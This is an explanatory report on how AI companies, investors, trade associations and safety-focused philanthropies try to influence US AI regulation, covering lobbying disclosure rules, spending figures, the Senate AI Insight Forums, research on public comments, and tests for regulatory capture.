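# How advocacy, lobbying and status-seeking shape which AI regulations are pursued

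## Who tries to influence AI rules, and how can influence be shown?

AI regulation consists of the statutes, agency rules and official guidance that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of it is still at the proposal stage. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a Brennan Center tracker that lists more than 150 federal AI bills from the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, and most federal bills die without a vote. Lawmakers therefore choose among far more proposals than they can pass, and many organisations try to influence which ones they choose. Some want binding safety rules for the most capable models. Others care more about discrimination, jobs or children's use of chatbots, and many want as little new law as possible.

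Advocacy is any organised effort to win support for a policy, whether through briefings, advertising, public campaigns or lobbying. Lobbying means contacting officials to influence a particular law, rule or decision. American law requires disclosure of only some lobbying.

### The actors

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most direct stake in AI rules, though each law sets its own threshold for the term. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ policy staff and pay lobbyists, but they do not all want the same rules. Investors, chiefly venture capital firms, hold shares in many AI start-ups and tend to oppose requirements that small companies could not afford. Trade associations represent many companies, which allows a member to oppose a bill without attaching its own name.

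Philanthropies pay for research, salaries and training. Think tanks turn research into proposals that officials can use, and advocacy groups press for or against those proposals. Some of these funders and groups belong to the AI safety community, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as mass death or loss of human control over AI. Others work on civil rights, labour or consumer protection and regard that concern as a distraction.

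Congressional and agency staff write most of the text of AI rules. These staff include policy fellows, who are specialists working in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, often with a salary paid by an outside funder. The Horizon fellowship is one example in AI. People in all of these places also have careers to think about. Status, meaning their standing with peers, funders and officials, brings them jobs, grants and invitations.

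### From agenda to enforcement

An American rule passes through four stages: agenda, drafting, adoption and enforcement. Different people can intervene at each.

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems and remedies officials will consider, before anyone drafts a text. If a committee chair uses her one free hearing slot for deepfakes, she can't use it for the security of AI models. Almost anyone can try to influence these choices, including a think tank with a timely report, a company that invites staff to a demonstration, or a parent whose story reaches the newspapers. Influence is hardest to trace at this stage because there are no drafts to compare.

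A much smaller group drafts the text. In Congress, aides to a member or a committee decide what a bill should do, and lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel put it into statutory language. In an agency, career staff and lawyers write the rules. Outsiders take part when an insider shows them a draft or accepts their suggested wording.

A bill becomes a statute through committee votes, amendments, passage by both chambers and the president's signature. Anyone who can sway a committee chair, a party leader or a few votes can influence the outcome, and so can anyone who can cause delay, because an unpassed bill dies when the Congress ends. Agencies follow a different procedure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and must consider them before it issues the final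 version.

Scholars disagree about how much those comments matter. Tran and colleagues review early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and later work by Yackee and others, with better data, that did find it. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court. If that is right, a company can learn very little about whether its comment influenced a final rule from seeing the comment discussed there.

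Once a rule is in force, agencies enforce it by writing guidance, opening investigations and settling cases. Congress sets the agencies' budgets, and companies challenge the agencies in court. A strict statute enforced by a tiny office may constrain companies less in practice than a mild one enforced by inspectors, so a group that lost when the rule was adopted can still win during enforcement.

### What the actors exchange

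Officials and outsiders deal with each other because each has something the other lacks. An aide who covers AI alongside several other subjects needs someone to explain, at short notice, what a computing threshold for AI training is, and perhaps to supply a paragraph of bill text that works as intended. Companies, think tanks and fellows can do both. In return, they get access, which lets them make their case while the text can still change.

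Scholars worry that those who supply expertise to officials can choose what the officials learn. Information capture is the influence that regulated parties gain when officials depend on them for facts and analysis. AI seems especially open to it because the companies know their own models best. Tran and colleagues examined one possible channel, public comments. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal requests for information and proposed rules about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. At a given comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

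This result is useful but limited, because it measures what commenters supplied and not what regulators did with it. It also covers only public comments, and a company with technical information to present can ask an agency for a meeting. Expertise from outside industry isn't free of politics either. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and others, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties were cited by both sides.

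Money mostly influences AI rules indirectly. Paying an official for a vote is a crime, so donors fund things that can affect the vote, such as experts' salaries, advertising and election campaigns. Endorsements cost less and sometimes have more influence. A bill's sponsor can persuade undecided colleagues more easily if she can announce that both a frontier developer and a child-safety group support it, and either organisation can withhold its endorsement until it gets an amendment it wants. Reputation takes longer to build. Officials consult an expert again if the expert's last draft caused no trouble, and they gain credit themselves for leading on a fashionable subject.

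### Legal forms and what they disclose

How much of this the public can see depends largely on legal form. The main federal statute is the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter. (The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026) give January 2029 as the date of the next adjustment.)

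Registrants then file quarterly reports that give their lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, along with the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the names of their lobbyists. For a new lobbyist, they must also list any senior government or congressional post from the previous 20 years. Twice a year, registrants and individual lobbyists report their federal political contributions.

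The Act's disclosure rules leave large gaps. Filers do not have to report which side of an issue the client took or which official the lobbyist met. Most career civil servants are not "covered officials", so a company can brief an agency's scientists without making a lobbying contact. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of two lawyers who serve the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying; the other spends 25% but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns. The Act's definition of lobbying also excludes state lobbying, appeals to the public, and the media fees for advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. Some organisations may instead report under tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying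 and appeals to the public, so two organisations' totals may not measure the same thing.

For non-profit organisations, the tax code matters more. The table below combines the rules in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), written for the Congressional Research Service, with the election-law rules for super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

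| Legal form | Lobbying | Election activity | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | None | Go to the tax authority, not to the public |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Generally taxed at 20% from the first dollar | None | Public |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group or 501(c)(6) trade association | Unlimited, if related to its purpose | Allowed, if not its primary activity | Absent from its tax return |
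| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited independent spending | Public, in election filings |

A public charity can choose a numerical limit on its lobbying. The limit is set on a sliding scale, which starts at 20% of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its mission and is capped at $1 million for charities that spend more than $17 million (IRS, *Measuring lobbying activity*). A charity that spends $2 million on its mission may spend $250,000 on lobbying. If it exceeds its limit, it owes a 25% tax on the excess, and if it goes far enough over for several years, it can lose its tax exemption. Chung cites an estimate that under 2% of charities choose this test. The rest must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their activities, a standard Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague.

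Much influential work does not count as lobbying under these tax rules. Chung lists nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social issues that does not address specific legislation, and testimony that a legislature has officially requested. A foundation can therefore fund a think tank's study of AI licensing, and the study's author can present it to a committee that invites her, without either having lobbied in the tax-law sense. Groups that want to lobby more can pair a 501(c)(3) charity, which takes tax-deductible gifts for research, with a 501(c)(4) organisation, which lobbies. The Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement in 1983, when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. A 501(c)(4) group can also give to a super PAC. The election filing then names the group but may leave out its funders.

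### Capture, and the problem of proof

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. People on every side of AI policy accuse their opponents of it. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom (2013) called the idea "much-abused" and asked for more rigour. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) proposed a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture, they argued, should offer a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

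For AI, the hardest part of showing capture may be providing a model of the public interest. Someone who fears that advanced AI will kill a great many people and someone who fears that safety rules will hand the market to three companies have no common baseline for judging whether a rule departs from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss also allow that interests other than industry could distort a rule in the same way, including activists who value safety more than the public does, so the same question applies to safety advocates. A finding of capture doesn't by itself justify repeal. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and "weak" when special interests have reduced the benefits of a rule that still does some good.

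There is a serious case for expecting regulatory capture by default. Dickinson argues that badly designed technology rules concentrate their benefits on established firms and spread their costs over everyone else. Because the firms organise and the public does not, companies like Google and Facebook end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. The argument goes back to the economist George Stigler, who held in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. This is a reasonable prediction about regulation in general, but it doesn't establish what happened to any particular rule.

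Stigler looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that the rule was meant to benefit them. Carpenter and Moss quote Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. That reply seems to me decisive if read as a point about method.

 

Daniel Carpenter argues, as Tran and colleagues summarise him, that a rule's matching one group's preferences is not enough to show regulatory capture. The industry may have benefited by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

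Two cases show how easily people skip this step. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. A lobbyist's or advocate's account of his own success has much the same weakness. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to federal cotton-dust limits, and he presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. They may have, but inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American policy would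 also have kept the limits in place.

### Four checks for influence

Whether a group changed a rule is a narrower question than whether an industry captured it, and it does not require agreement about the public interest. Four checks help to answer it:

1. What did the text say before the group acted?
2. What did the group ask for, and when?
3. What changed afterwards, and how closely does the change match the request?
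4. What else could explain the change?

The checks work best on amendments, because drafts and letters are dated. They work poorly on agenda-setting, and also when a lawmaker softens a bill because she expects a company to object, since nobody has asked for anything. A failed check therefore leaves influence unproven but does not rule it out.

In an invented case, a House committee publishes a bill that would require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to a federal agency within 24 hours. A company called Larkfield AI thinks the deadline is too short. On 10 March it writes to committee staff to ask for 72 hours, and its lobbying report for the quarter lists the bill and $300,000 of spending. On 2 April the committee publishes a revised bill with a 72-hour deadline. Larkfield's policy director tells her board that the letter worked. A critical newsletter says the company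 bought itself two extra days.

Both are wrong. On 3 March the agency had told the committee that it had nobody on duty at weekends and wanted 72 hours, the period it already used for another kind of report. The committee's lawyer changed the working draft on 5 March, five days before Larkfield wrote. The first check should have used that working draft as the "before" text instead of the published bill, and the agency's request answers the fourth. Larkfield got exactly what it asked for without having influenced the change, but an outsider who had only the two published bills, the letter and the lobbying report would have had good reason to believe the newsletter.

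If the agency's staff had taken the 72-hour figure from a briefing Larkfield gave them in February, the company would have caused the change after all. The briefing would not have counted as a lobbying contact if those staff were career civil servants.

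## How do AI companies reach and persuade officials in Washington?

AI companies meet officials and write material for their staff. They also hire people who have worked in government, join trade associations and pay for research. The part of this spending they must disclose under federal law has risen fast.

### What the companies report spending

Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists in 2022, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. In the third quarter of 2026, all three set company records for lobbying spending. Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large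 technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 13.1 or 16.6 | 3.6 or 5.3 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 or 10.1 | 2.7 or 3.0 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 or 6.0 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
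| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Where a cell has two figures, two counts disagree. The higher counts for Alphabet and Microsoft are Issue One's, as reported by Raw Story for 2025. The lower ones come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* for 2025 and from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) for the spring of 2026. Nvidia's $6 million is Infobae's figure. Meta's 2025 total is also Issue One's, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The 2025 totals for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The last entries for Google and Microsoft are the usual quarterly levels given in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

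The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024 and $1.49 million in 2025 up to August, according to The American Bazaar. The 2025 figure was slightly more than the $1.40 million its trade group, the National Venture Capital Association, had spent. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists five outside lobbying firms that a16z paid between 2023 and 2025. Mehlman Consulting received the most, $620,000, for work on AI and digital assets.

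Estimates of AI companies' lobbying spending differ substantially. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the reporting arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's. That makes Nvidia's spending hard to compare with the others', but it can't explain why the same three filings would produce two different totals. Some counts may add the separate reports filed by outside lobbying firms, which would double-count any fees the clients had already included.

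Even accurate filings need not name the officials lobbyists met, and they do not divide spending among issues. Meta's lobbyists work on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, so nobody can tell from its $26 million total how much it spent on AI rules. Almost all of Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI. Meta's lead in spending on AI rules is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though the filings don't show by how much.

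Lobbying forms list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't reveal whether it supported or opposed a provision, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. The filings therefore don't support a claim as strong as that of Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO's article also notes that some AI companies favour more oversight.

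Companies sometimes spend more on lobbying because they are in trouble with the government, so higher spending doesn't always mean more influence. Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026. In between, it fell out with the Pentagon over the military uses it would allow. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the subjects the company had raised with lawmakers included defence procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline, and its quarterly spending rose again. The government's decisions drove at least some of this lobbying.

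### Meetings, and the Senate's AI Insight Forums

In a routine contact, a company's lobbyist asks a congressional aide for a half-hour meeting and may bring an engineer or executive to explain the technology. They leave a page or two on how a bill would affect the company and what wording they would change, and the lobbyist calls again before the committee acts. The company benefits from meeting early, before the aide has written text to defend. Large companies can do this in many offices at once. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet.

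Unlike a private meeting, congressional testimony is on the record, so rivals and critics can check it and reply. Committee staff choose the witnesses, who submit written statements, speak briefly and answer members' questions. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and people have argued ever since about whether he meant it and whom it would have helped.

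The best-known private meetings on AI were the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine of them in the autumn of 2023 to help senators work out what AI legislation should contain. Guests at the opening session on 13 September included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, along with Elon Musk, Bill Gates and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schumer also invited union leaders and the head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The press and public could not attend. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away and complained that Congress was taking private advice from monopolists.

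A lobbyist could not have arranged that much access, and little of it would appear in a lobbying filing. Chief executives rarely spend enough time lobbying to count as lobbyists under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, so their companies need not list them.

The effect of this access is less clear. After the opening forum, participants generally thought that government should regulate AI but should not hurry. The second forum, in October, included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr among its 21 invited guests. Afterwards, Senator Mike Rounds said that AI would need $56 billion over three years. In May 2024 Schumer, Rounds and two colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI and left most regulatory questions to Senate committees. The roadmap looked to critics like what the companies had asked for.

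The $32 billion figure predates the forums. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had recommended it in 2021, two years earlier. Schmidt, a former technology executive, chaired that commission, so he may well have helped produce the number through an official post that involved no lobbying. The preference for slow regulation is harder to trace, because senators with no agreed bill and a divided Congress had their own reasons to go slowly. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time Schumer's party lost its majority.

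Access to the White House has since become more important. Issue One reports that Zuckerberg joined Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Andreessen on a White House advisory council on AI, and that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026. Issue One presents this access as bought. The companies' spending and access did rise together, but any president would probably talk to the head of the company that makes most of the world's AI chips. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* also infers too much when it describes the reversal of a ban on selling advanced chips to China as a reward for big spenders. Nvidia wanted that reversal and its lobbying budget grew about sevenfold in 2025, but the administration also had to consider its trade negotiations with China.

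Politico reported a case in 2024 that comes closer to showing persuasion. IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others told lawmakers that strict safety rules would let China take the lead in AI from America. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, called licensing for frontier models "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues were growing more sceptical too. His co-chair, Ted Lieu, who had earlier said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent before he would support it. The timing is consistent with the companies having changed lawmakers' minds. But Lieu's stated reason was that advocates of regulation had not described the danger concretely enough, and Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, may have needed little persuading.

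### Draft text and analysis for overworked staff

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, as companies may have done in their months of talks with Obernolte. Older theories treated lobbying either as a trade of support for votes or as persuasion, in which a group supplies information that changes a legislator's mind. Both imply that lobbyists should instead concentrate on people who are undecided or opposed. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offered another explanation.

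In Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, a senator cares about many subjects but can make progress on only a few, because each takes staff hours, expertise and knowledge of where colleagues stand. A lobbyist supplies some of each. Progress on the lobbyist's subject then takes her office less work, so she does more of it, even though her opinions haven't changed. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because it is worth something only if the senator also puts in effort.

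Suppose a senator's aide can spend ten hours a week on AI policy, and an amendment on model testing would take her thirty. Without help, she would drop it and work on something she could finish. If a company's lawyers do most of the drafting and add a summary of each clause, a list of likely objections and the names of four senators who might cosponsor, she can finish the amendment in her ten hours. The senator already liked the idea, but the senator would never have introduced the amendment without the company's help.

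AI is a good subject for lobbying that helps officials who already agree with a company. Dickinson, drawing on work by Thomas Metcalf, points to the speed of technical change, the gap between what companies and officials know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the venture firm as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides, who already wanted light regulation, as the firm does. Advising them looks like wasted effort if the purpose of lobbying is to change minds, but it fits the theory that lobbying subsidizes the work of allies.

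If companies gain influence by helping legislators who already agree with them, that influence is harder to prove. The final text matches what both the company and the legislator wanted, so comparing the company's requests with drafts can't show whether its help made a difference. That depends on whether the proposal would have existed without the help, which only people in the legislator's office are likely to know. A company can also shape the agenda this way without misleading anyone. Even if all its material is accurate, Congress ends up with more finished proposals on the subjects that somebody could afford to staff.

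Companies sometimes propose language that works against a bill's aims. Issue One, which opposes Meta in the fight over the Kids Online Safety Act, alleges that the company worked behind the scenes to add language to the bipartisan Senate bill that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Because Issue One is an opponent, its account calls for the same caution as a lobbyist's claims about their own influence. Verifying it would require the proposed language and evidence of who sent it.

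### Former officials and trade associations

A company that hires a former official gets someone who knows how a committee works and whose calls the committee's staff will return. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave, and former House members for one. The ban covers only contact with officials, so former members can spend the waiting period advising their new employers on whom to approach and what to ask for. OpenAI hired Chris Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House, in 2024. People also move from industry into government, as Sriram Krishnan did when he left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the Trump White House on AI.

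Clients might pay former officials for their knowledge or for their connections, and it is usually impossible to tell which. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. Their revenue fell by 24% when that senator left office. They still knew as much about subjects such as tax or telecoms, so the lost revenue is a fair measure of what clients had been paying for the connection.

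An official who moves from a company into government can bring her industry's views with her and act on them without anyone lobbying her. But presidents choose people who share their views, so an administration that wanted light AI regulation would have found someone to recommend it even if it hadn't hired from a venture firm.

A trade association's members pay dues and agree on a position, and its staff then write the letters and attend the meetings. Because the members must agree, the group tends to take positions that none of its large members will veto, which often means opposing a bill instead of proposing one. The reported lobbying sums are small. Issue One reports that TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000 in the second quarter of 2026. NetChoice's figure is a poor guide to its importance, because the group does much of its work by suing to block state internet laws, and litigation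 does not count as lobbying. Newer groups are growing quickly. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, as local opposition to data centres became a national political issue.

### Research that companies pay for

A company can reach officials indirectly by funding a university laboratory, giving researchers computing time, sponsoring a conference or commissioning a report from a think tank. Months later, a witness may cite the resulting research to a congressional committee under the university's name. The money does not appear in a lobbying filing unless the company uses the research to prepare for a lobbying contact.

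Even if the researchers are entirely honest, funding can affect which subjects they study, because a topic that nobody funds gets fewer papers. Critics of the AI industry often compare it with the tobacco industry, where there is some direct evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Natalie Hemmerich and others of public comments on federal tobacco rules. It found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that had not been peer reviewed. This is a reason to check who funded a study, but it doesn't show whether AI companies have behaved the same way.

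### Which channels do experts think matter most?

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande put this question to 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy, which companies were influencing the process, and how. Most of the experts' worries were about capture that led to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. The channels they raised most often were these:

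| Channel | Roughly what it involves | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some problems and remedies | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Control over what officials can learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
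| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much each channel changed policy, so 15 mentions against 7 does not mean twice the influence. The sample is also small, and the counts for academic capture and media capture differ by only three people. AI policy experts know one another and read the same articles, so agreement among 15 of them is much weaker evidence than 15 independent observations.

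The top result, agenda-setting, is also hard to test because it leaves almost no documents behind, so an expert who believes in it will rarely meet evidence against it. The experts may still be right. Lobbying scholars have long suspected that the most important influence happens before anyone writes a draft, and people who work in the field notice things that no dataset contains. The interviews are most useful for identifying possible forms of influence to investigate, and researchers have so far been able to study very few of these properly.

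### What companies put in public comments

Written comments to federal agencies are one of the few channels where outsiders can read what a company submitted. A November 2026 preprint by Tran and colleagues is the most detailed study of such comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, and kept 40 dockets (each the public file on one proposed rule or request for information) from ten agencies. All 40 dealt mainly with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

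The dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded the 10,452 shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as copies from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664 to analyse. They used a language model to extract the citations. When they tested it on 101 documents they had annotated by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format. They then compared the number of citations per comment across types of commenter. Their statistical model controlled for comment length and accounted for some organisations commenting often and some dockets calling for more evidence than others.

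A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Among comments of the same length, those from universities had 2.40 times as many and those from civil society groups 2.32 times as many, or nine to ten each. Government bodies had 2.15 times as many as businesses, and trade associations 1.67 times. Only individuals cited less than businesses. The margins of error for universities and civil society groups overlap almost entirely, so it is unclear which group cited more.

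The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations make the legal case. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 42% of research citations. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that no type of commenter used preprints significantly more than another.

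The researchers found no reliable difference between how much businesses and other commenters cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do it more, as food companies had in public health consultations. A small set of 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of self-citation. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

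These results weaken a version of the information capture argument that goes back to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking through the volume of technical information they submit. If AI companies were doing this in public comments, their comments should cite many technical sources, but they cite fewer than those of almost every other group. Businesses sent 709 comments, more than any other group, but this did not make up for citing fewer sources in each one. The researchers' self-citation analysis covers 748 research works that businesses cited and 1,302 that civil society groups cited.

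Citations are an imperfect measure of information, though. A developer that tells an agency what it found when it tested its own unreleased model can cite nothing and still supply a fact the agency could not get anywhere else. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their largest category, websites, mixes companies' technical reports with blog posts and much else. They interpret the low citation counts as a sign that businesses rely on status and experience instead of outside evidence. That may be right, but an official who defers to a company's experience still depends on the company for information.

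The study covers only public comments, so it can't distinguish a company with no informational advantage from one that saves its advantage for private briefings, since both would write comments with little information. The researchers themselves think industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They could not test the comments' effects on regulation, because many of the 40 dockets have not yet led to one.

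Anyone who tries to fill that gap may find their comments cited without changing the rule. In Love's study of 854 federal rules, most citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the study, the comments that agencies cite and then reject come particularly from well-resourced groups.

Other research, including Yackee's work on business influence, suggests that comments have more effect. Former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. These findings could fit with Love's, since agencies might change a rule's text in response to only a minority of comments, and businesses might write a disproportionate share of those. Nobody has yet checked whether this holds for AI rules.

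### What general research on lobbying leads one to expect

There is little direct evidence about AI, so research on other subjects is the best guide to what money and connections are likely to achieve. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, is the most thorough study of what money achieves. It followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for up to four years each and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy did not change on most of the issues, and the side with more resources won only slightly more often than it would have by chance.

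Money may still matter despite this weak relationship, which Baumgartner and colleagues explain in two ways. Large interests often oppose each other, so a rich company may face other rich companies. Current policy also reflects the power of past winners, and wealthy groups may have got most of what they wanted years ago, which a study of new lobbying campaigns won't capture. The strongest pattern in the data was the advantage of defending the status quo, since opponents can defeat a proposal by stopping it at any stage of the process.

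The status quo in federal AI policy has been few binding rules. On this evidence, companies that want to keep it that way should usually win, and would usually win even if they spent much less, so their victories are poor evidence of what the spending achieved. Companies that want something new, such as a federal law to override state AI rules, should expect to struggle despite their money.

The main study of lobbyists' connections is *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi. They used federal lobbying records to see whether lobbyists specialise in subjects or in politicians, and found evidence of both. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to switch to the subjects the new committee handled. This suggests they were selling access to the politician, since a specialist in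 health policy would have no reason to take up defence just because a senator had. They also found a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listened to. Clients paid a premium for connections more consistently than for expertise.

AI could be an exception, because few people in Washington understand how the models work and both parties seek out those who do. The early signs are mixed. Companies send technical staff to brief officials, but Bloomberg Government found that in 2025, a record year for AI lobbying, a firm with ties to Donald Trump rose to the top of the lobbying industry.

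## How did AI safety funders place people and ideas in Washington?

Both AI companies and specialists funded by philanthropy offer to explain AI to officials. Since 2019 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given well over $100 million to think tanks and a fellowship programme that supply Washington with specialists in AI and related technologies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

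### The grants

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | $55 million | Launch |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First class of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
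| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Not stated |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

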